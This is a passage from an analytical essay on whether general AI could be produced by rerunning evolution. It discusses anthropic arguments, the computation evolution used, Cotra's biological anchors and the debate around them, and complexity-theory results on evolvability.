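Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom work through two leading approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your "reference class". Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would find this if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred would if it landed tails, so you should favour heads by 100 to 1.

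If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. You should then favour tails by 100 to 1 before you look at your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing a low room number moves the odds back by the same factor, so you end up thinking heads and tails are equally likely.

Self-sampling can be applied to evolution with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class. Every member of that class comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, whether intelligence is common or extremely rare. Both hypotheses therefore make it certain that we would observe that we evolved, so that fact alone gives premise 2 no support.

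The self-indication assumption reverses this conclusion. Suppose that intelligence arises either on one living planet in ten or on one in a million, and that we initially think these equally likely. The first hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many civilisations, so we should favour it by 100,000 to 1. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, the factor is about 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hypothesis that intelligence is hard to evolve by 10^24 to 1, we should still favour the hypothesis that it is easy by about 10^976 to 1.

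The self-indication assumption does not favour the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily, because it counts only observers in our situation. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years. We also see no aliens, and if intelligence were very common, another civilisation might have colonised the Earth before we evolved. An advocate of the assumption can answer that civilisations may be common but interstellar travel impossible, an explanation the assumption itself strongly favours.

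Many people are suspicious of the self-indication assumption because its conclusions are so strong. Under it, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman calls the case for easy evolution based on this assumption "almost an a priori argument". Someone who accepts premise 2 on this ground has learned very little from biology, since almost any fossil record would have led to the same conclusion.

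### Evidence from other animals

Under the self-sampling assumption, estimates of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve depend more on the biological record. Observers must find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they need not find that unrelated animals evolved anything similar. If they do, that is evidence that the steps involved are not extremely hard.

Moravec's octopus example bears on how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom report that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. From there, evolution produced memory, complex learning and tool use in both octopuses and our own line. Crows, which separated from our line about 300 million years ago, can bend a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, and elephants,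 which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's is therefore unlikely to take an astronomical amount of luck.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last stage, from the intelligence of crows or elephants to that of people, could still be very hard. But the absence of rivals isn't strong evidence of this, because the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so. Humans have driven many species to extinction and already occupy the niche of dominant tool-user.

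All these animals inherited their nerve cells from the same ancestor. Nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, and that event could have been arbitrarily improbable. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made its descendants' brains easy to enlarge. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The shared luck could even be recent. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs opened the way for larger brains in both mammals and birds, then elephants and crows owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do, so they count for less as independent cases.

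A crow's intelligence may also be the wrong kind. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which beats people at chess but uses methods that are hard to extend to anything else. If the algorithms in a crow's brain are similarly limited, the ease of evolving them has little bearing on AI.

### Evidence from timing

The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the date at which humans appeared that most planets like ours probably become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. Evolution took more than four billion years to produce us, and the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a little over one billion. Before looking at the evidence, we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable, rather than far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared early. So it is probably far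 longer, which counts against premise 2.

But the same dates also limit how many improbable steps there can have been. Call a step "hard" if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period. Because such a step has a small and roughly constant chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. For n hard steps in sequence, the chance that all of them have happened is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period of length T, the fraction that have already succeeded by time t is therefore

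(t / T)^n.

Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period. If evolving intelligent life took one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets that succeeded would do so at least as early as ours. With seven hard steps the share would be 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, which agrees with a figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated in 1998. With twenty it would be about one per cent, and with a hundred, two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps.

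The model also implies that, on planets where all the hard steps occur, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 intervals of equal average length. With seven steps, each interval averages about 700 million years. Two hard steps in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split would be a remarkable coincidence, so Shulman and Bostrom are confident that there was at most one. Shulman extends this conclusion to the whole period since the first primates. If most of the hard steps came early, they may have been steps such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, which an engineer with a computer doesn't need to reproduce.

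However, the dates are almost no guide to how hard each hard step was. Hanson explained this with a burglar who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. In his example, we hear only about burglars who succeed. A lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years look the same in these reports, because both opened within the hour in the rare successful attempts. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000, provided there were few others like it.

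The model can also miss dead ends. If the first kind of nervous system to appear on a planet took over all the available niches, and most kinds could never evolve intelligence, few planets would produce it. But on the planets that did, intelligence would not arrive unusually late.

According to Shulman, the animal evidence and the dates leave three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm, there may be a hard step between crows or octopuses and people, or our wormlike ancestor may have had an exceptionally lucky kind of brain. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record gives premise 2 moderate support under self-sampling, mainly because it rules out many specific ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. For engineers, the third possibility is the least worrying, since they can study and imitate nerve cells that evolved only by luck.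 The second would be worse, because researchers could build a machine with the abilities of a crow and still be far from their goal.

### How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs both premise 2 and a fast enough computer. To estimate how fast, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that engineers simulate the nervous systems of all the animals that evolution tested. They leave out bacteria and the chemistry of cells, since a computer runs on electricity and doesn't have to reinvent metabolism. They count neurons because scoring candidates usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary search, and scoring an intelligent creature means letting its brain develop and learn.

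About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because fewer than ten million people were alive at any one time before agriculture, and together they had under 10^18 neurons.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and a model of the cell's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Still more detailed models cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as that, while models that treat groups of neurons together cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. The range is therefore from about 1 to about 10^10 FLOPS per neuron. Finally, the computer has to fit a billion years of evolution into a year, so it must run a billion times faster than life:

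10^25 neurons × (1 to 10^10) FLOPS per neuron × 10^9 = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOPS.

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. A figure of 10^31 would require each simulated neuron to use only one operation every thousand seconds.

The correction slightly strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's argument. They wrote that a century of continued progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, supercomputers would need about 120 years to reach the corrected lower figure of 10^34 FLOPS and nearly 190 to reach 10^44. A century would have been almost exactly enough to reach their published lower figure of 10^31.

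A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the simulation would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The total would be the same if it ran for ten years on a computer a tenth as fast.

Evolution was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, because natural selection was not directed at it. Bigger brains need more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn becomes useful. Much selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, for example by setting a graded series of intelligence tests, and would then need far less computation than evolution used.

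We don't know how much less computation engineers would need than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom write that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table applies these savings to both ends of the corrected range.

| Saving from better search | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^41 FLOP | 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 3 × 10^46 FLOP |
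| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

For comparison, outside estimates put the largest AI training run of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A saving of five orders of magnitude would leave the project billions of times larger than that run. A saving of 25 orders would reduce the low estimate to less than an hour's work for one good graphics card, and the high estimate to about the size of an existing training run. Whether artificial evolution is out of reach or easy to run therefore depends far more on the unknown saving than on the counts of insects and neurons.

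Nobody can measure in advance how much computation engineers would save either, because measuring it would require a search that already works. An engineer can justify a large estimate only by knowing which tests to set and which changes to try, so the relocation objection applies here too. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough and relied instead on the argument from problem difficulty.

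### Cotra's evolution anchor

An influential forecast later used an estimate of evolution's computation. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford it. Since nobody had trained one, she based the estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

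She gave most weight to three anchors that start from the human brain. They assume a neural network that performs about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The training cost is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the computation per second of experience and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants fitted to data, and K × P^α gives the number of examples the network needs. H is the "horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience the network needs before it can tell whether it did well. Cotra thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible, and this was her biggest source of uncertainty. Because the total is proportional to H, her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

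The evolution anchor is the highest of the six. It assumes that our training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so that training would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOPS, and assumed that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. This gives

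10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, so the inputs give 2 × 10^41, a difference that doesn't matter at this level of precision. The result is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range. They counted insects and Cotra counted worms, but both arrive at about 10^25 FLOPS for all nervous systems alive at one time. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a more detailed model of each neuron would raise either figure by many orders of magnitude.

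Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent and reserved another 10 per cent for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. Her combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by about 2052. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that, on the evolution anchor alone, the chance reached 50 per cent only around 2090 and then levelled off.

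Some readers cared about the evolution anchor more than its weight suggests, because it seemed to set an upper limit on the computation needed. One of them, Nuño Sempere, accepted that a project using as much computation as evolution would have a high chance of producing human-level intelligence. But Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that Cotra had counted only the neurons' computation. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation must also compute the animal's surroundings. He compared this to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which must track the board as well as run its neural network.

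Sempere did not say how much this would add, but his examples suggest that it depends on how much detail each animal needs. He mentions a 60-petaFLOPS (6 × 10^16 FLOPS) supercomputer built for weather simulation. Running it for 600 million years would add about 10^33 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41, but a weather model is far too coarse to contain a worm's surroundings. He also estimates that the video game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS. If each of the 10^21 worms needed its own world at that level of detail, the total would rise to about 10^49 FLOP.

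Shulman and Bostrom had considered the same difficulty and thought it manageable. AI programs often learn in very abstract worlds, such as simple games or collections of theorems to prove. Shulman and Bostrom expected that a world designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, and that engineers could test a creature's competence without simulating its whole life. Their view is plausible, but it rests on judgment because nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simple world.

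Rerunning evolution could take far more computation than Cotra estimates if its success on Earth was lucky. Her figure covers one planet on which evolution succeeded. If evolution normally needs a trillion planets to succeed once, rerunning it would take about 10^53 FLOP on average. Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't rule this out.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. Moravec's comparison with flight illustrates the point. Someone who added up all the energy that flying animals had ever used would have learned nothing about how much the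 first aeroplane would need, or when somebody would build it.

The conversations begin with Moravec's prediction of AI by about 2010. A character representing Open Philanthropy answers that Moravec made an obvious mistake by counting the computation needed to run one brain and forgetting the far larger amount needed to train it. Cotra's anchors include training. Yudkowsky's character replies that the mistake seems obvious only to someone who has known only deep learning. People in 1988 did not know which method would succeed or how much computation it would need, and in his view people in 2020 did not know either.

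The Open Philanthropy character also suggests that forecasters must work with the best methods they know. Nobody in 2020 knew a better way to train a mind than gradient descent, so an estimate based on gradient descent was the best available. This is a reasonable defence of making an estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is any good. If researchers regularly find methods that need less compute, forecasts based on present methods will regularly be too late.

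A more modest reply is that the anchors give a soft upper bound. Researchers may find a method that needs less compute, but if they don't, the known methods will work with roughly the amount estimated. Yudkowsky's character answers that a forecast centred on 2050 is then predictably too late and should not be anyone's best guess. The two sides are closer here than their tone suggests, because Cotra's model did include an allowance for better algorithms. They disagree largely about how big that allowance should have been.

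Events have mostly supported Yudkowsky. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the dispute in 2022, compared Cotra's forecast with what happened. He found that she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. She was far off on algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she had assumed. Over five years, 30 per cent a year cuts the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about four, while 200 per cent a year cuts it by a factor of about 240. Cotra had warned in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. In August 2022 she moved her own median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040.

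This bears on the assumption that our methods are only about as efficient as natural selection, but it does not contradict the count of how much computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The largest training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly one part in 200 trillion of Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Because the anchor assumes the methods of 2020, the newer run should be credited with five years of better algorithms. Crediting it with a factor of 240 makes it equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP, which is still about a trillion times less than the anchor. Companies have probably trained larger models since, but even a run a hundred times larger would fall short by a factor of about ten billion.

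Systems trained with a trillionth of the computation that Cotra estimated for evolution write working software, hold conversations in many languages and solve difficult mathematical problems. Among animals, only humans do such things, and they appeared at the end of the evolutionary process that her estimate covers. Engineers therefore do not need anything like evolution's computation to produce these abilities, so 10^41 FLOP is a poor estimate of what building AI requires, and at most an upper bound.

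The comparison is limited because these systems still do worse than people at some tasks and learned from text that people wrote, an advantage that evolution did not have. It also does not show that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to evolve intelligence from scratch. That depends on how much compute engineers would need to simulate an environment and on whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence, and the success of systems trained by gradient descent is no evidence about either.

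## What complexity theory proves about evolution

Shulman and Bostrom used the history of animals to investigate whether evolution needed luck. Computer scientists have approached the question by proving that variation and selection can reach some kinds of result in polynomial time but not others.

### Valiant's definition of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted to know which biological mechanisms can evolve in realistic populations and periods without unlikely events. In *Evolvability* (2009), he considers something like a cell that needs to make a protein in some situations but not others. The cell's situation consists of n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each on (+1) or off (−1). An input might record whether the cell is making some other protein. In each situation one response is best for the organism, and the rule that always gives the best response is the ideal function, f.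 The organism's genes encode some other rule, r. Valiant calls r a representation, and it corresponds to a candidate in the search.

Each experience puts the organism in one situation x, which occurs with probability D(x). The organism gains a point if r gives the same response as f and loses a point if it doesn't. The performance of r is its average gain,

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n situations. A rule that is always right has a performance of 1, one that is right half the time has 0, and one that is always wrong has −1.

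Each generation then has three steps:

1. Mutation produces a set of variants of r. The size of this set may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the error that is acceptable at the end.
2. Each variant goes through a sample of experiences, also limited to a polynomial number, which gives an estimate of its performance.
3. If any variants beat r by at least a small margin t, one of them replaces r. If none does, the next rule is one that scored no more than t below r, which may be r itself.

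The margin matters because small advantages are hard to measure. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 experiences, so a polynomial number of experiences can't reveal an exponentially small advantage.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable over D if the same way of encoding and mutating rules works for every function in the class. To work, it must raise performance above 1 − ε from any starting rule within a polynomial number of generations, with probability greater than 1 − ε.

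Valiant allows any mutation procedure that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, including copying and deleting whole stretches of DNA. But selection may use only a candidate's overall performance, not the details of the experiences in which the candidate went wrong.

### A class that evolves and a class that does not

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable if all situations are equally likely. A monotone conjunction is a rule that responds only when every input in some group is on. With n inputs, the search has to find the right group among 2^n possibilities. Each mutation adds an input to the candidate's group, removes one, or swaps one for another, so each candidate has only about n² variants to test.

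For example, suppose the ideal is to respond when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all on. The first candidate always responds, so it is right in one situation out of eight. Adding x₄, which is irrelevant, makes it right half the time, because it now responds less often. Adding x₁ raises this to 3/4, adding x₂ to 7/8 and adding x₃ to 15/16. Removing x₄ then makes the rule perfect. Every step, including the addition of x₄, is a single mutation with a measurable benefit.

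The number of generations grows only slightly faster than n, but the number of experiences that Valiant's proof allows for each candidate grows as (n/ε)^6. With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, this is about 10^18 experiences per candidate, ignoring constant factors, though a tighter proof might need far fewer.

The result also depends on the starting point. If rules may require some inputs to be off, the search can start from a rule whose requirements contradict the ideal ones. Such a rule almost never responds, which is usually correct because the ideal rule seldom responds either. Valiant expected it to be hard to improve through small changes. Conjunctions that may require inputs to be off are also evolvable if evolution can always start from the rule with no requirements.

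Parity functions are not evolvable under the same distribution. Suppose the ideal is to respond when an odd number of x₁, x₃ and x₄ are on. A candidate that applies this rule to only x₁ and x₃ is right only when x₄ is off. That is half the time, the same as for a candidate that uses none of the three inputs.

The same holds for any two parity functions over different groups of inputs. At least one input belongs to only one of the groups, and switching it changes one function's response but not the other's. If we pair the situations that differ only in that input, the two functions agree in exactly one situation of each pair. Among parity functions, only the ideal one and its exact opposite have a performance other than 0, so selection cannot favour one of the others over another.

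Candidates of another form can match a particular parity function on slightly more than half of inputs, but they can't do this for many parity functions. For any candidate, the squares of its performances against all 2^n parity functions add up to 1. With 100 inputs, a candidate can therefore reach a performance of 0.01 against at most 10,000 of the 1.3 × 10^30 possible ideals. A search that tests a polynomial number of candidates will almost always get scores indistinguishable from 0. Valiant's own proof relies on a 1998 theorem by Michael Kearns about learning from statistics.

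The landscape is as flat as the all-or-nothing score in the 100-bit example, yet the problem is easy to solve from individual experiences. Each experience, together with its ideal response, shows whether an odd or even number of the unknown group's inputs were on, which gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A little over 100 random experiences are usually enough to identify the group, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second.

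Valiant conceded that parity may look unnatural as a biological function, but replied that his theory predicts this, since evolution can't rely on functions that don't evolve. His proof that parity can't evolve needs no unproved assumption. His result for a second example, rules that respond when enough inputs from some group are on, does need one. If the candidates must also take this form, these rules aren't evolvable over every distribution unless efficient randomised methods exist for all problems in NP, the class used to define NP-hardness.

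### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In 1984, Valiant introduced an influential definition of learning called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives examples with the right answers and must find, in polynomial time, a rule that is probably almost always right. Valiant showed that every evolvable class is also PAC-learnable. The converse is false, because parity functions are PAC-learnable but not evolvable.

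Vitaly Feldman identified exactly which kind of learning evolvability corresponds to. In Kearns's model, a learner can't see individual examples and gets only approximate statistics about them, such as how often the first input is on when the right answer is "respond". A correlational statistical query is more limited and returns only how closely a proposed rule agrees with the right answers. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states Feldman's 2008 theorem that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if it is learnable with correlational queries. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) notes that Valiant's work immediately implies that evolvable classes are learnable in this way. The converse is harder to prove, because it requires turning a learning algorithm into mutation and selection.

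In this model, evolution is a restricted learner, and ordinary learning algorithms can learn any class that it can evolve. Turing worried that a pupil learns little from rewards and punishments alone, and the parity example shows how severely that restriction can limit learning. An engineer who has the individual examples but uses only a total score discards information. Where such examples exist, this counts against the claim that evolutionary search is a good method.

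The theorems give limited support to the claim that engineers can repeat what evolution did. If a mechanism is evolvable, a learning algorithm can also acquire it in polynomial time. But in Valiant's proof the learner simulates evolution step by step, so the proof does not show that learning would take less computation than evolution did. The learner also needs to know the best response in each example, and nobody can supply those responses for general intelligence.

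Feldman's construction shows that a suitable evolutionary algorithm exists, but not that biology has one. In *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, Angelino and Kanade point out that the construction may need arbitrarily complex intermediate candidates. In effect, the mutation procedure can carry out the steps of a learning algorithm that somebody designed. In *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set*, Nock and Nielsen (2017) object that earlier positive results on related problems each relied on disproportionate restrictions, for example on the starting point, the distribution or the mutations.

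Which functions can evolve also depends on the scoring rule. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) showed that a large class of evolutionary algorithms becomes possible if selection penalises the square of a candidate's error, and that these algorithms improve without setbacks. He concluded that evolvability was more versatile than people had reason to suspect. Parity still can't evolve, because it can't be learned even with Kearns's less restricted queries.

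### The time needed to find a new gene

Valiant's model leaves the form of the genome open, but Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) modelled DNA directly in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* and asked how long a population takes to discover a gene with a new function. A gene is a sequence of L letters from an alphabet of four, and L is about 1,000 for a typical bacterial gene. They assumed that mutations change one letter at a time and are rare enough for selection to act on each one separately. They also assumed that a sequence has the new function if it differs from a central sequence in at most a fraction c of its positions. Outside this target region, the fitness landscape is flat, so the population drifts.

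The expected time to reach the target is exponential in L if c is below 3/4, and polynomial otherwise. When i letters are wrong, i mutations correct a letter and 3 × (L − i) spoil one. These numbers are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong, as is typically the case in a random sequence. Closer to the centre, more mutations are harmful than helpful, so the population tends to drift back towards that point. With 500 of 1,000 letters wrong, for instance, harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones by three to one.

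The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives the expected number of steps. The two largest figures for 1,000 letters are extrapolations from shorter sequences.

| Fraction of letters that may be wrong | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 7.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

Life on Earth has had at most about 10^14 generations. Searching in parallel hardly helps. With a sequence of 1,000 letters, half of which can be wrong, 10^24 independent searches over 10^14 generations would have less than one chance in 10^26 of success. Adding more randomly scattered targets doesn't help enough either. For the same sequence length and error allowance, Chatterjee and colleagues' lower bound is about 2 × 10^54 steps divided by the number of targets, so even with 10^30 targets the search would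 take more than 10^24 steps.

A fitness slope helps if it is long enough. Suppose each correct letter raises fitness by one per cent in a population of 1,000. If the slope extends across the whole space, the condition for polynomial time holds even when the target allows only about one wrong letter in 6,900. But if the slope starts only once half the letters are right, the population must first drift to where it starts, which takes about 10^65 steps for 1,000 letters.

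Chatterjee and colleagues propose that evolution avoids this problem through a "regeneration process", in which gene duplication or a similar event repeatedly produces starting sequences only k mutations away from a target. Most of the resulting searches drift away and fail, but with L × (4L)^k searches, at least one will almost certainly succeed. For L = 1,000 letters, this is 4 million searches if k is 1, about 6 × 10^13 if k is 3, and about 10^39 if k is 10, so the starting sequences must be very close to the target. The process must also keep producing them, because the expected time for any single search is still exponential. Evolution can therefore solve a new problem quickly if it has already solved a very similar one and can keep returning to that solution.

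In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke argued that this work added little to biology. He wrote that the exponential times follow from assuming wide flat regions in the landscape, and that regeneration amounts to assuming a landscape without them. In his view, the two results together show only that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. Other mathematicians had found that the time grows only logarithmically on a perfectly smooth landscape with one peak. Wilke also cited evidence that evolution does find new functions, including bacteria and simulated organisms that acquired complex abilities within a few thousand generations. One estimate was that 18 human genes had arisen from non-coding DNA since our split from chimpanzees.

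Wilke is right that the calculation can't show how hard any actual gene was to evolve, because nobody knows how close together the useful sequences are. The theorems are more useful to someone designing a search, because they show that repeated starts near a known solution can get around a wide flat region. Chatterjee and colleagues suggested testing this in the laboratory by damaging a known gene with k mutations and counting how many attempts it takes to recover the function.

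### Hills that take too long to climb

Artem Kaznatcheev argued in the journal *Genetics* in 2019 that, flat regions aside, evolution may be unable to reach even a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes his idea as turning the mountain into a maze. A mutation that raises fitness may always be available, but interactions between genes can make the path to a peak extremely long. With 100 genes that each have two forms, there are 2^100 genotypes, so a path can pass through an enormous number of them while fitness rises a little at every step.

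Kaznatcheev's result concerns finite landscapes that don't change over time. A follow-up, *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), summarises it as distinguishing easy landscapes, where evolution quickly reaches a local peak, from hard ones, where it can't reach any in polynomial time. The follow-up represents both kinds as sums of the effects of many separate interactions between genes.

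His claim covers every evolutionary process, whatever its population size or pattern of mutation. For landscapes with a compact description, nobody can yet prove such a general claim without assuming that certain problems have no efficient solution, because the proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Most computer scientists believe this assumption is true.

No such assumption is needed if a search learns about the landscape only by testing candidates and the scores may be arbitrary. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, cites bounds for this case. In the worst case, finding a local peak among strings of n bits takes a number of tests proportional to 2^(n/2) × √n, and finding the highest peak takes about half of all 2^n strings. For 100 bits, that is roughly 10^16 and 6 × 10^29 tests. The paper calls the second bound "too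 pessimistic". Both bounds, like the no-free-lunch theorem, cover functions far less orderly than real problems.

Telescopic Turnip's *The computational complexity of progress*, a popular account of Kaznatcheev's work, concludes that some features can never evolve on planetary timescales. This may be true, but a theorem about how time grows on the hardest landscapes doesn't identify any such feature. Evolution can also produce something useful without reaching a peak. A population on a hard landscape can keep improving indefinitely, which is why Kaznatcheev connects his result with open-ended evolution. Human brains need not be at a peak of any kind, so they could have evolved on a landscape that is hard in his sense.

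### The landscape on which brains evolved

None of these theorems shows whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve. A theorem about the worst case shows that hard landscapes exist, and a theorem about a chosen distribution may fail when the distribution changes. Parity illustrates the second point. Suppose each input is on only a tenth of the time, and the ideal depends on three of them. A candidate that checks none of the three is now right 76 per cent of the time, rising to 82 per cent with one correct input and 90 per cent with two. The landscape is no longer flat, although the ideal function is the same. If the ideal depends on 50 inputs, however, the improvement from the first correct one is so small that detecting it would take nearly 10^11 experiences.

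To apply such results to brains, researchers would need to know which changes to a nervous system are one mutation apart, how each change affects survival, and how often each situation arose. Nobody has characterised that landscape. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, which does apply complexity theory to the evolution of minds, is also about what a process can solve reliably in every case.

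The models also keep fixed some things that evolution can change. The 2025 paper *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* compares the origin of cells with nuclei to a pattern in algorithms for problems such as planning the shortest tour of many cities. As the problem grows, the time needed rises, then falls once the search shifts to another type of solution. If evolution went through such a shift, the difficulty of extending the old kind of solution was a poor guide to what came next. The paper acknowledges that evolution does not strictly provide solutions, so the comparison is an analogy, not a theorem about cells.

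Valiant had his own explanation of how evolution could produce complex organisms even though it can evolve only limited classes of functions. A few simple rules evolve first, and their outputs become inputs for the next set of rules. Repeating this can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is beneficial by itself and belongs to an evolvable class. Valiant calls the process "evolvable target pursuit" and says suitable targets arise from a "serendipitous" combination of the environment and what had evolved before. The theorems cover each stage but not how likely a planet is to have a long enough series of stages, so the question of luck that Shulman and Bostrom raised remains open.

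In Valiant's model, evolution is a form of learning, so an animal's abilities combine what its ancestors learned over billions of years with what it has learned in its own life. He suggested that anyone building a system with human-level abilities should treat the whole task as learning, and that the training data may have to cover what evolution learned as well as what individuals learn from experience.

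## The objection that evolution only moves the difficulty

Some theories of the human mind rely on evolution much as proposals to evolve AI do. They explain how people can think quickly by assuming that evolution has already done the hard part. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three such theories and proved that the hard part is still intractable when evolution has to do it. Their paper is about natural minds, but it gives a mathematical form to the objection that evolution only moves the difficulty.

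### Three theories that rely on evolution

On the classical account of rational action, the mind considers every available action and picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Finding that action is NP-hard. For example, someone with 100 yes-or-no decisions that affect one another has 2^100 combinations to consider. People usually decide within seconds or minutes, so many cognitive scientists think the mind must be doing something easier.

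According to resource-rationality, the mind weighs the quality of a decision against the effort of reaching it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues objected that this makes the calculation harder, because the mind must also work out how much thinking is worthwhile. Supporters replied that people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, and that evolution has already found good ones for most decisions.

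Gigerenzer's own theory, the adaptive toolbox, does not use optimisation at all. In this theory, people have a collection of simple heuristics that ignore most of the available information but work well enough in the right circumstances. Evolution produced these heuristics and determined when people use each one.

Massive modularity is the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, such as one for spotting cheats in social exchanges. Each module has access to only a small part of what the person knows, which keeps its task simple. Evolution supplied the modules and made them work together.

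All three theories guarantee that thinking is fast. Rich and colleagues asked whether evolution could have found a design for such fast thinking in a reasonable time.

### Adaptation as a computational problem

They describe evolution's task with the following ingredients:

- a set S of situations that the organism may face;
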